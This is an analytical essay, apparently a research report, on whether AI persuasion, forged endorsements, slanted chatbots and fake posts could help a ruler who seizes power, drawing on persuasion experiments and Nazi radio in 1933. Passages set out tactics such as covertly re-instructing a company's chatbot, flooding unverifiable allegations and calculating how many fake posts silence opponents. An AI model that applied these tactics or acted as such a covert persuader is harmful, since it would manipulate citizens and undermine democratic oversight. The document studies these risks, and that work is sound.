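How many people hear a leader deny a fake recording may matter more than how convincing the fake is. Suppose a fake recording of an opposition leader fools 60 percent of the leader's supporters. A few hours later, the leader denies it on live television, reaching 80 percent of those who were fooled and convincing nine in ten of them. About 17 percent of the supporters still believe the fake. If the leader is in a cell and can only smuggle out a note, the denial might reach just 20 percent of those who were fooled. Even if it again convinces nine in ten of the people it reaches, about 49 percent of the supporters still believe the fake.

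A forged endorsement is most useful to a ruler who has already detained the person he is imitating or cut off their communications. Such a ruler could have silenced that person without AI, and Brody and Shapiro's account suggests that silence alone helps him considerably. The forgery also makes the silence look like agreement, when people might otherwise suspect that the leader is under arrest. If opposition leaders are free and can broadcast, the forgery might help him for a few hours. It could also backfire by prompting a cautious politician, who had hoped to say nothing for a week, to condemn the seizure of power that evening.

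Less prominent people are easier to impersonate. A bishop or a provincial mayor has a smaller audience but fewer ways to reach it to deny a false endorsement, and a journalist cannot quickly check forty apparent endorsements. Some people may also be too afraid to issue a denial.

An AI system may be able to use real statements that politicians have already made, as Clayton and Willer did, instead of forging new ones. Software with data on whom each citizen trusts could search years of speeches for a remark, such as a complaint about a corrupt Congress, and send it to the people it is likely to move. The speaker could object that the remark was old and about something else, but could not deny making it.

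## What a personalized AI conversation does to opinions and actions

An AI system can argue a new ruler's case in its own words, to one citizen at a time, and answer each person's objections. Researchers have tested conversations like this on more than 100,000 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. The topics were policies, candidates and charities. The results show how far AI can move an opinion or prompt an action in a few minutes, but they are only indirect evidence of whether it could help a usurper.

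### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard. Paid participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

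The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics by vote and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each with the public. The best performers in both groups could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
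|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 pp |
| AI without those limits | about 13 pp |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

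Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI conversations with campaign advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Conversations with AI raised the share in favor by 20 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign-style video. AI arguments against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an advertisement.

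However, the advertisements lasted at most a minute, while the conversations typically ran to seven exchanges, so AI had far more of people's attention. Several of the same researchers ran a similar experiment with an older model in December 2024 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*, 2025). Better models may explain the change, but the earlier experiment also compared AI with a three-minute video, which was harder to beat than the shorter advertisements.

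### Why making more claims seems to work

The results with limits on length and speed in the table suggest that AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on long, fast replies. Without the limits, AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared.

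They think the difference comes from how many factual claims each side could fit into a conversation. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, and their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

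It isn't clear why making more claims helps. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, found much the same. In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Instructing the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points but made them less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A model told to invent its evidence was no more persuasive than the same model told to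 use real evidence, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

The evidence that making more claims persuades people is mixed. Chen and colleagues gave some of their models the same instruction to rely on information, which raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut the effect of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. How heavily a conversation relied on sources and numbers had no measurable connection with how far the person moved. The human-speed test changed the length, the delay and the number of claims all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Much of the supporting evidence also comes from overlapping teams. The number of claims predicts persuasion well in those teams' experiments, but it may not do so in general.

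If it does hold more widely, a poor case hurts a usurper less than it should. The general who arrested the cabinet can't truthfully say much in his own defense, but an AI system could give every citizen thirty allegations about the ministers he arrested. Unlike a claim that a garrison has joined him, an allegation that a minister has a secret bank account abroad can't be checked within a week. In the model by Boleslavsky and colleagues, the plotters only need people to doubt the ruler they removed, and unverifiable allegations are well suited to creating that doubt.

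### Conversation matters more than personal data

An AI can personalize a conversation by using what it knows about the person, which is often what people fear about AI persuasion, or more simply by replying to what the person has just written. The *Levers* experiments tested the two separately.

To measure how much conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a fixed 200-word message by the same AI model instead of talking with it. The conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The message moved people by about 7 percentage points and the conversation by about 10, so a text that was identical for everyone achieved roughly two thirds of the effect. This matters for a seizure of power because a ruler can broadcast a fixed text, and a broadcast also creates common knowledge, which thousands of private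 conversations do not.

Personal data added much less, 0.43 pp on average and no more than 1 pp with any method. In some conversations the AI knew the person's starting opinion and the reasons they had given for it. In others, the researchers had trained the AI on details such as age, party and ideology, or had trained a second model to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person.

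*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a well-known experiment, seemed to show the opposite. In it, 900 people argued an assigned side of an American political or social question for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant moved toward its side were 81 percent higher than against a human opponent. For example, if the chance was 50 percent against a human, it would be about 64 percent against GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform people.

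Salvi and colleagues originally also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49 percent increase in the odds with personal data, but the plausible range runs from a 3 percent reduction to a 128 percent increase, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. The experiment also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. If AI persuades mainly through the quantity of its claims, that instruction removed its usual advantage and perhaps made personal details matter more.

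Other results are mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither customized nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. The much larger *Levers* experiments are better evidence on conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested AI-written charity appeals in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A new ruler with outdated or muddled records could therefore do worse with personalized messages than with generic ones.

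Salvi's and Hackenburg's teams gave AI only a few facts about each person. Neither tested an AI that had read years of someone's private messages, which a government that controls telephone companies might be able to supply. Personal data could also help a ruler find out who already sympathizes with them, a use these experiments did not examine.

### Firmly held views move less

Most of these conversations concerned policies on which many people have no strong opinion. Views of presidential candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the experiment took place in late August and early September 2024, when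 most voters had heard a great deal about both candidates.

People rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI. The AI knew their initial preference, Science in Poland reports, and tried to stay respectful and factual. The AI moved people's preferences by 2 or 3 points toward the candidate it supported. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the overall effect was not huge but substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

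The same team also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double digits. The most likely reason for the difference is that few voters had thought much about psychedelics, while nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump. In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp).

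Citizens have had years to form a view of a president who refuses to leave office, so the 2 or 3 points for candidates are probably the better guide to how far AI could improve his standing. An obscure colonel might gain more, since people know as little about him as they did about the psychedelics proposal. But they may have firm views on whether soldiers should take power at all, and those views would help him in Mali and hurt him in Mauritius.

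People may also be more suspicious of the ruler's AI than participants were of the researchers' AI. Participants in the Harris and Trump experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still shifted their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labeling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive. Neither finding covers a chatbot that people know to be working for the man who has just arrested their government. Someone who fears that the chatbot reports to the police may only pretend to agree with it.

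### Getting people to act

Changing people's answers on an opinion scale is of limited use to a ruler who needs them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking with an AI. Its two experiments randomly assigned each of 14,779 British adults to one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and submit the form.

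The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used partly different causes and models, and instructions designed specifically to prompt action, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that AI had become more persuasive.

AI can also persuade people to donate money. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

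In the first petition experiment, which tested 15 combinations of AI models and instructions, the combinations that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. In the second, which tested eight approaches, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. The best approach for signatures, which let the AI choose among several methods, raised signing by 24 points.

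The lack of a connection comes from comparing versions of the AI, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, chance could also hide a moderate connection. But opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

This suggests that AI could bring out a new ruler's existing supporters faster than it could create new ones. Suppose that 300 of a town's 1,000 adults sympathize with the general, and that 60 of them would normally come to a rally for him. If AI raised attendance among sympathizers by 20 percentage points, as it did for signatures, another 60 would come. The crowd would double without anyone changing their mind, and an honest poll would still show 30 percent support. But an officer deciding whether to back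 the general might see the crowd and not the poll. Journalists also couldn't expose the crowd as they might expose fake accounts, because the people in it would be real.

But attending a rally is more demanding than filling in a form. The petition experiments included one tedious task, in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. Talking with the AI led to only 2.3 extra clicks on average, and even that result depended on a single petition. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they tested only actions that demanded little of people.

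After a seizure of power, that caution means the experiments are a better guide to what AI might do for the ruler's supporters than for the opposition. Where the general's troops control the streets, signing a declaration of loyalty carries little risk and may even be prudent, while someone who signs a petition against him could lose their job or their freedom. If the general is visibly losing, the risks are reversed, and his sympathizers have good reason to stay at home.

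Opponents who become less hostile could help a new ruler if they merely acquiesce, even if they never act on his behalf. A woman who planned to join a strike, but now thinks the old cabinet may have been corrupt, might go to work instead. This is a plausible use of AI persuasion in a seizure of power, but the petition and donation experiments only tested whether people could be persuaded to do something, and persuading them to do nothing may be easier or harder.

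Signatures could also serve as what Beetham calls expressed consent. If an AI system persuaded a million sympathizers to sign an oath, the ruler could show the signatures to courts and foreign governments, though judges as strict as Fiji's would presumably ask what happened to people who refused.

### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after some of the *Levers* conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted a month.

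In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to people who had talked with AI or expert persuaders five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

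The small effect that remained after ten months is evidence that AI had changed some people's minds. If participants had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the effect probably wouldn't have lasted that long.

The effects of a conversation don't always fade over shorter periods. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot changed how wrong people judged certain actions to be, and the change was as large two weeks later as on the first day. But the experiment had only a few dozen participants, so the *Levers* figures deserve more weight.

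Suppose a ruler's AI moves opinion by 13 points on the first day and its effect fades as it did in the *Levers* experiments. About 5 points would remain after a month, so presumably at least that much would remain on day 10. Serrano's self-coup lasted only about a week, and fading would take away only part of the effect in that time. A ruler who needed people to hesitate for just a few days would not need the effect to last for months.

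Lasting legitimacy depends on a belief as settled as the invented shopkeeper's, and a conversation that leaves an effect of 2 points after ten months does not produce one. The ruler could repeat the conversations, but researchers do not yet know whether repetition sustains the effect, adds to it or bores people. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive AI conversations with the same people over time, may help answer this.

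A temporary effect could still contribute to legitimacy indirectly. AI might keep opponents quiet for three weeks, during which the rival cabinet gives up and foreign governments recognize the general. If he stays in power, people may then start to rationalize his rule, as in Laurin's experiments, for reasons unrelated to what the AI told them.

### Evidence closer to accepting an unlawful ruler

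Agreeing that banks should stop financing oil companies is very different from agreeing that a man who lost an election may stay in office. One experiment is somewhat more relevant because it measured support for democratic norms. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about political questions such as postal voting. Most argued with an AI that took the opposite side, while a small comparison group wrote an essay alone. The researchers hoped the conversations would reduce political hostility and strengthen support for these norms.

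Among people who argued for their own views, those who did so in conversation with the AI ended with less support for democratic norms than those who wrote essays, by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. Among people who had to argue against their own views, support for democratic norms was higher after a cooperative discussion with the AI than after a combative debate with it. The AI made little difference to political intolerance.

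This is weak evidence. Only 58 people wrote essays, some defending their own views and others arguing against them, and Zhu and colleagues treated the question as exploratory. The AI also was not trying to weaken anyone's belief in democracy. If the result is real, a single conversation about something else can slightly shift support for democratic norms. An AI arguing for a usurper might not shift it much further, since people may defend a principle more firmly when they notice someone attacking it.

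Researchers could test this more directly by telling participants about a president who stays in office after losing an election, having an AI defend him, and then asking whether officials have a duty to carry out his orders.

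## From an experiment to a whole country in days

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders and found that AI moved participants' opinions by 12.9 percentage points in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people have such a conversation, and the study paid its participants to take part.

Suppose the new ruler of a country of 40 million adults offers everyone a conversation with an AI that defends him. If the conversation moves each person who takes part by 12.9 points and has no effect on anyone else, average opinion shifts by 12.9 points multiplied by the share of adults who take part.

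| Adults who take part in a week | People | Conversations under way at any moment | Rise in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800,000 | About 1,100 | 0.3 pp |
| 10% | 4 million | About 5,600 | 1.3 pp |
| 50% | 20 million | About 27,800 | 6.5 pp |

These figures are for opinion right after the conversation, before the effect fades, and assume that nobody argues back. Even then, an ordinary poll could not detect the change in the first row.

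The share of adults that a 6.5-point average rise brings over to the ruler depends on how many were already close to the middle of the 0-to-100 scale, and it need not be 6.5 percent. Suppose ten people talk with the AI and each moves up by 13 points. If five started at 45 and five at 80, all ten now rate the ruler above 50, twice as many as before. If the five doubters had started at 20, they would end at 33 and nobody would have changed sides.

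The table probably overstates how much support the ruler would gain. Hackenburg's participants had signed up for online surveys, and people who would never choose to talk with a persuasive AI may respond differently. The citizens most willing to talk with a general's AI would also tend to be those who already liked him, so the conversations could raise their support less.

### Attention is scarcer than computing power

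The ruler would need about 117,000 human canvassers, each talking for 40 hours without a pause, to reach half the country in a week. AI removes the need for these canvassers at little cost. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the computing cost of one conversation at about 5 cents. At that rate, 20 million conversations would cost $1 million. Their conversations were shorter than Hackenburg's, but most governments could afford ten times that amount.

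Finding 20 million people willing to spend 14 minutes each would be much harder. Chen and colleagues built their study around this difficulty, using Zaller's point that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory experiments skip the first step. To see what happens outside the laboratory, the researchers bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. When they then offered $1 to anyone who took part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred.

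If every adult in the imaginary country saw such an offer and responded at the same rate, about 350,000 would have a conversation, and average opinion would rise by about 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter cost between $48 and $74 through a chatbot and $100 through video advertisements. Their comparison favors the chatbot by assuming that it would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while an advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its experimental effect. The 1 percent was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, whose median guess was 14 percent. At 14 percent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. In their later experiment, Chen and colleagues found newer models more persuasive than advertisements, but they again measured people who were already in the conversation.

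Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analyzed 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as mail, phone calls and doorstep visits. Their best estimate is that this contact has zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. They argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most can infer what they want to know from a candidate's party. Contact did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where they have no party label to go by. It also often persuaded voters many months before a general election, but that effect faded before the vote.

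A president who refuses to leave office would face the conditions in which contact had no effect, while an unknown colonel's first week in power looks more like the start of a campaign. These experiments also predate today's chatbots, which may be more persuasive than a leaflet once someone is talking to them.

### People who come to the chatbot themselves

A ruler may not have to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. When soldiers appear in the streets, people urgently want to know what has happened, and many would ask a chatbot they already use.

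*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, in an October 2026 survey of 5,273 people, 8 percent of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. About half of American adults use chatbots for some purpose, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), so many more could turn to one in an emergency. In a survey covering 48 countries and territories, 10 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's summary. Press Gazette adds that weekly use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States.

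Most of these people are looking for information. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 248,935 political messages sent to AI systems and found that 65 percent asked for information or an explanation. Most of the rest were about drafting or documents.

The middle row of the table, in which 10 percent of adults take part in a week, therefore looks realistic even without recruitment, and a crisis could push the share higher. But someone who asks whether the banks will open tomorrow isn't spending 14 minutes discussing the general's right to rule, so most such exchanges would probably have an effect well below 12.9 points.

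### Slanted chatbots and control of the company

Those questions help the ruler only if the answers favor him. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment in which 336 people talked with chatbots instructed to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. The chatbots changed people's attitudes, and the conversations suggested that people with moderate views moved most, while some with extreme views became more entrenched.

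A smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), compared three kinds of chatbot. After talking with one that always disagreed with them, 59 percent of people changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent for a balanced chatbot and 33 percent for one that reinforced what they already thought. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

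In the larger experiment, the researchers slanted the chatbots through their instructions. A company can change the instructions of a running service without training a new model, so a ruler who controlled the company could slant its chatbot within days. He would already have an audience, because people bring their own questions to chatbots, and they would not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that political bias built into a chatbot can shift users' opinions without their noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides of a dispute can use the best AI, the companies that supply it can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for.

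A chatbot's persuasiveness depends a lot on whether users know it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people this reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points. They also argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder. Telling them only that they were talking with an AI did not reduce the effect.

Suspicion of the company may matter too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, some after reading that it had a political bias. The strongest warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, who co-founded the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from the party the reader opposed. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was biased.

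A general who sends troops to a chatbot company's offices on the first morning of a coup gives users an obvious reason to distrust the company. They may switch to a foreign competitor if they can still reach one. A sitting president who had quietly gained influence over the company months earlier could keep users' trust for longer. Control of a chatbot company, like AI that does officials' jobs, is therefore more useful for a self-coup than for a sudden military coup.

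### German radio in early 1933

German radio in 1933 gives some idea of how fast one-sided media can move opinion in a real country. The governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, had kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the radio. Before the election on 5 March he spoke on it 16 times, and the Nazis shut out every other party except their coalition partner.

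In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues measured the effect by comparing places with good and bad reception. They calculated radio signal strength in about 950 districts from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. The Nazi vote had grown more since the previous election, in November 1932, in districts with better reception. They estimate that five weeks of broadcasts raised the Nazi vote by 2.9 points, from the 41.0 percent the party would have won without radio to 43.9 percent. That was about a quarter of the party's gain since November.

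Places with good reception were also more urban and might have turned toward the Nazis for other reasons. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, occupation, religion and votes in 1924, before most people could listen to the radio. Stronger evidence comes from 1930, when the radio carried pro-government news and better reception slowed the Nazis' growth. A hidden difference between the districts could explain both results only if its effect reversed when the broadcasts became pro-Nazi.

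The effect was fast but modest. In 1934 only a third of German households owned a radio, and the 1933 campaign mainly targeted poor workers, who seldom had one. Adena and colleagues calculate that the broadcasts changed the votes of about 10 percent of listeners, assuming four voters listened per radio subscription. Phones, which nearly everyone carries, could reach more people, though people can also use them to hear other views.

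The Nazis also arrested Communist leaders, restricted the press and attacked their opponents' meetings that month. This happened in places with and without good reception, so it does not easily explain the difference between them, but the broadcasts might have achieved less in a country where opponents could campaign freely. Hitler had also taken office lawfully, and a third of voters had backed his party in November. The election measured growing approval for a leader who already had a large following, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a stranger who seizes power could come to seem legitimate.

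Radio may have done more to recruit party members than to win votes. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 percent of new party memberships in the first months of Nazi control to the broadcasts. This fits the petition experiments, in which AI mostly prompted action from people who already agreed. But joining the ruling party in 1933 was also a way to protect oneself.

Later broadcasts had the opposite effect on some audiences. Adena and colleagues counted anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper between 1935 and 1938 and found more of them, on average, where the radio signal was stronger. Among cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century, they took a pogrom during the Black Death as a sign of long-standing local anti-Semitism. In the cities without a pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 45 percent fewer letters and 28 percent fewer deportations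 of Jews, which until 1942 resulted largely from denunciations by neighbors. They suggest that listeners who recognized the propaganda as false thought worse of the regime.

Wider reach could therefore hurt a usurper among people who already despise him. Unlike a radio announcer, an AI can change its argument when a person objects, which might avoid some of this damage. But some people in the chatbot experiment became more entrenched even though they, too, were in a conversation.

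### When opponents can answer

Suppose the ruler's AI talks with 10 percent of adults in a week, and his opponents' equally persuasive AI talks with 8 percent. If the effects simply subtract, average opinion moves toward him by about 0.3 points, instead of the 1.3 points it would move without the opposing AI.

Competition may also weaken each side's messages. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments in which emphasizing one consideration had little or no effect on people who had heard both sides. Their own estimate of zero effect does not come from two campaigns canceling each other out, because the voters contacted in each experiment were chosen at random and the opposing campaign could not know whom to target in reply.

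A usurper's opponents may have an easier task than he does. Adena and colleagues calculate that pro-government radio in 1930 persuaded about 37 percent of its audience not to vote for extremist parties, while Nazi radio won over 10 percent of its audience in 1933. They advise caution in comparing the two figures, partly because the 1930 campaign lasted longer. But earlier research also suggests that media can turn people against a party more easily than win votes for one. The ruler can use this too, by attacking the government he removed instead of praising himself.

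Opponents can also rely on people citizens know. Hackenburg's debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that AI may not outperform someone the listener already trusts. A priest or a sister-in-law who calls the general a criminal may therefore be harder for AI to counter than a champion debater.

This changes if the ruler is the only one who can reach people. Adena and colleagues conclude that once the Nazis had sole control of the radio, their broadcasts undid the electoral effect of four years of pro-government broadcasts in about a month. A modern ruler who blocks his opponents' services but keeps his own running would have a similar advantage. If he shuts down the whole internet, he also cuts citizens off from his AI and has to rely on radio and television.

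### Would a far better persuader still need reach?

Researchers disagree about how much further progress in AI persuasion would matter. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the University of Oxford, doubts that AI persuasion will swing elections in the near future. He argues that political views are hard to shift, that messages compete for scarce attention, and that people find reasons to dismiss sources they distrust. He compares the worry to claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica swayed voters in 2016 with personalized advertisements, which later research largely debunked. Skeptics can also point out that better models do not always persuade much better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs* cites evidence that newer models, which reason before they answer, add little persuasive power.

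AI could prove more persuasive than it has been in experiments so far. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people, 43 of them both before and after coaching, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average. If AI is already more persuasive than the best people they could recruit, human skill is evidently not the upper limit. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust and feel attached to them, an effect that can't be measured in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

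The most that greater skill alone could achieve depends on where ratings start. If participants initially rate the ruler 40 on average, a perfect persuader would raise every rating to 100, an average gain of 60 points.

| Adults who take part | Rise with a 12.9-point effect | Rise with a perfect persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 pp | 1.2 pp |
| 10% | 1.3 pp | 6 pp |
| 50% | 6.5 pp | 30 pp |

Even a perfect persuader would need a large audience. It would have to talk with about 11 percent of the country to match what today's AI could do by talking with half of it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how strongly it persuades each of them.

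But a more skilled AI might also reach more people. If people enjoyed talking with it, they could stay longer, come back the next day and invite their friends. If participation doubled every day, it would grow from 2 percent of adults to 64 percent in five days, though the experiments provide no reason to expect growth that fast.

The two camps also picture the persuader differently. Simon mostly has in mind messages that must compete for attention. The more worrying case is an assistant that people already consult every day about their health, work and money, and whose answers suddenly change. If most of a country relied on one or two such assistants, the difficulty of reaching people would no longer protect it much. The outcome would depend on how quickly users noticed the change and whether they had an alternative.

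A few hundred officers, judges and editors may decide whether a seizure of power succeeds, and a ruler can reach all of them without AI. A superhuman persuader might therefore be most dangerous in private conversations with them. But private conversations don't create common knowledge unless the officers all consult the same AI adviser and know that they all do, as could happen in Forethought's scenario of a hacked adviser.

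## Manufactured agreement

A ruler can also change what people think everyone else believes without changing their own opinions. Fake accounts can make his opponents think they are few. If enough of them believe it, they stop speaking, and then each of them really does see very little opposition.

The theory behind this comes from the economist Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification, the same hiding of views that distorts polls after a coup. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable when most people want it gone, then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly. *Now out of Never* applies this to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves,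 about whether an uprising could succeed.

Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike hiding their views, though some mind it more than others. They therefore have a reason to stop hiding them as soon as it looks safe.

### How 200 fake posts can silence 60 people

Suppose 100 people in a town each post about the general who has just taken power, 60 against him and 40 for him. His opponents will speak only if at least 30 percent of the posts they see agree with them. Since 60 percent do, they all speak.

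The general's staff then add 200 fake posts praising him. The 60 opposing posts are now only 20 percent of the 300, so the opponents fall silent. That leaves 240 posts for the general and none against, although nobody has changed their mind about him. The staff needed only 101 fake posts to get this result.

Real people differ in how much agreement they need to see before they will speak. Suppose instead that 30 of the 60 opponents need to see 25 percent agreement, 20 need 12 percent, and 10 will speak whatever happens. The fake posts cut the opposing share to 20 percent, and the first 30 people stop posting. That leaves 30 opposing posts out of 270, or 11 percent, so the next 20 stop too. The remaining 10 write 4 percent of the posts and look like cranks. The fake posts directly silenced only half of the opponents, and another third stopped because that half had gone quiet.

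Researchers call this a spiral of silence. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) studied it on Reddit, a discussion site where people can post under invented names. In 439 survey responses from members of twelve communities, people were less willing to share a view when they thought they were in the minority. They were also less willing where moderators removed more content, and more willing where they thought the community held diverse views. The respondents risked little more than rude replies. After a seizure of power, opponents also fear arrest, which could silence them even without fake posts.

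A large march can reverse the spiral. Suppose all 60 opponents in the first example have gone quiet. They see no opposing posts, but they pass a march big enough to suggest that 60 percent of the town opposes the general. If they give the posts and the march equal weight, they estimate the opposition at 30 percent, just enough for them to speak. Their posts then bring the online share back up to 20 percent and their overall estimate to 40 percent, which gives them more reason to keep posting.

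Many people would trust the march more than the posts, since they can see the marchers' faces and may recognize some of them. Slee (2012) points out in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that it makes sense that people's willingness to act depends more on those they know than on strangers in a distant city.

A statement by a well-known opposition leader adds only one post to 240, but if everyone remembers that her party won 45 percent of the vote last year, they can use her statement to estimate how many others probably agree. If she makes it on live television, it also creates the common knowledge that officers look for in a coup.

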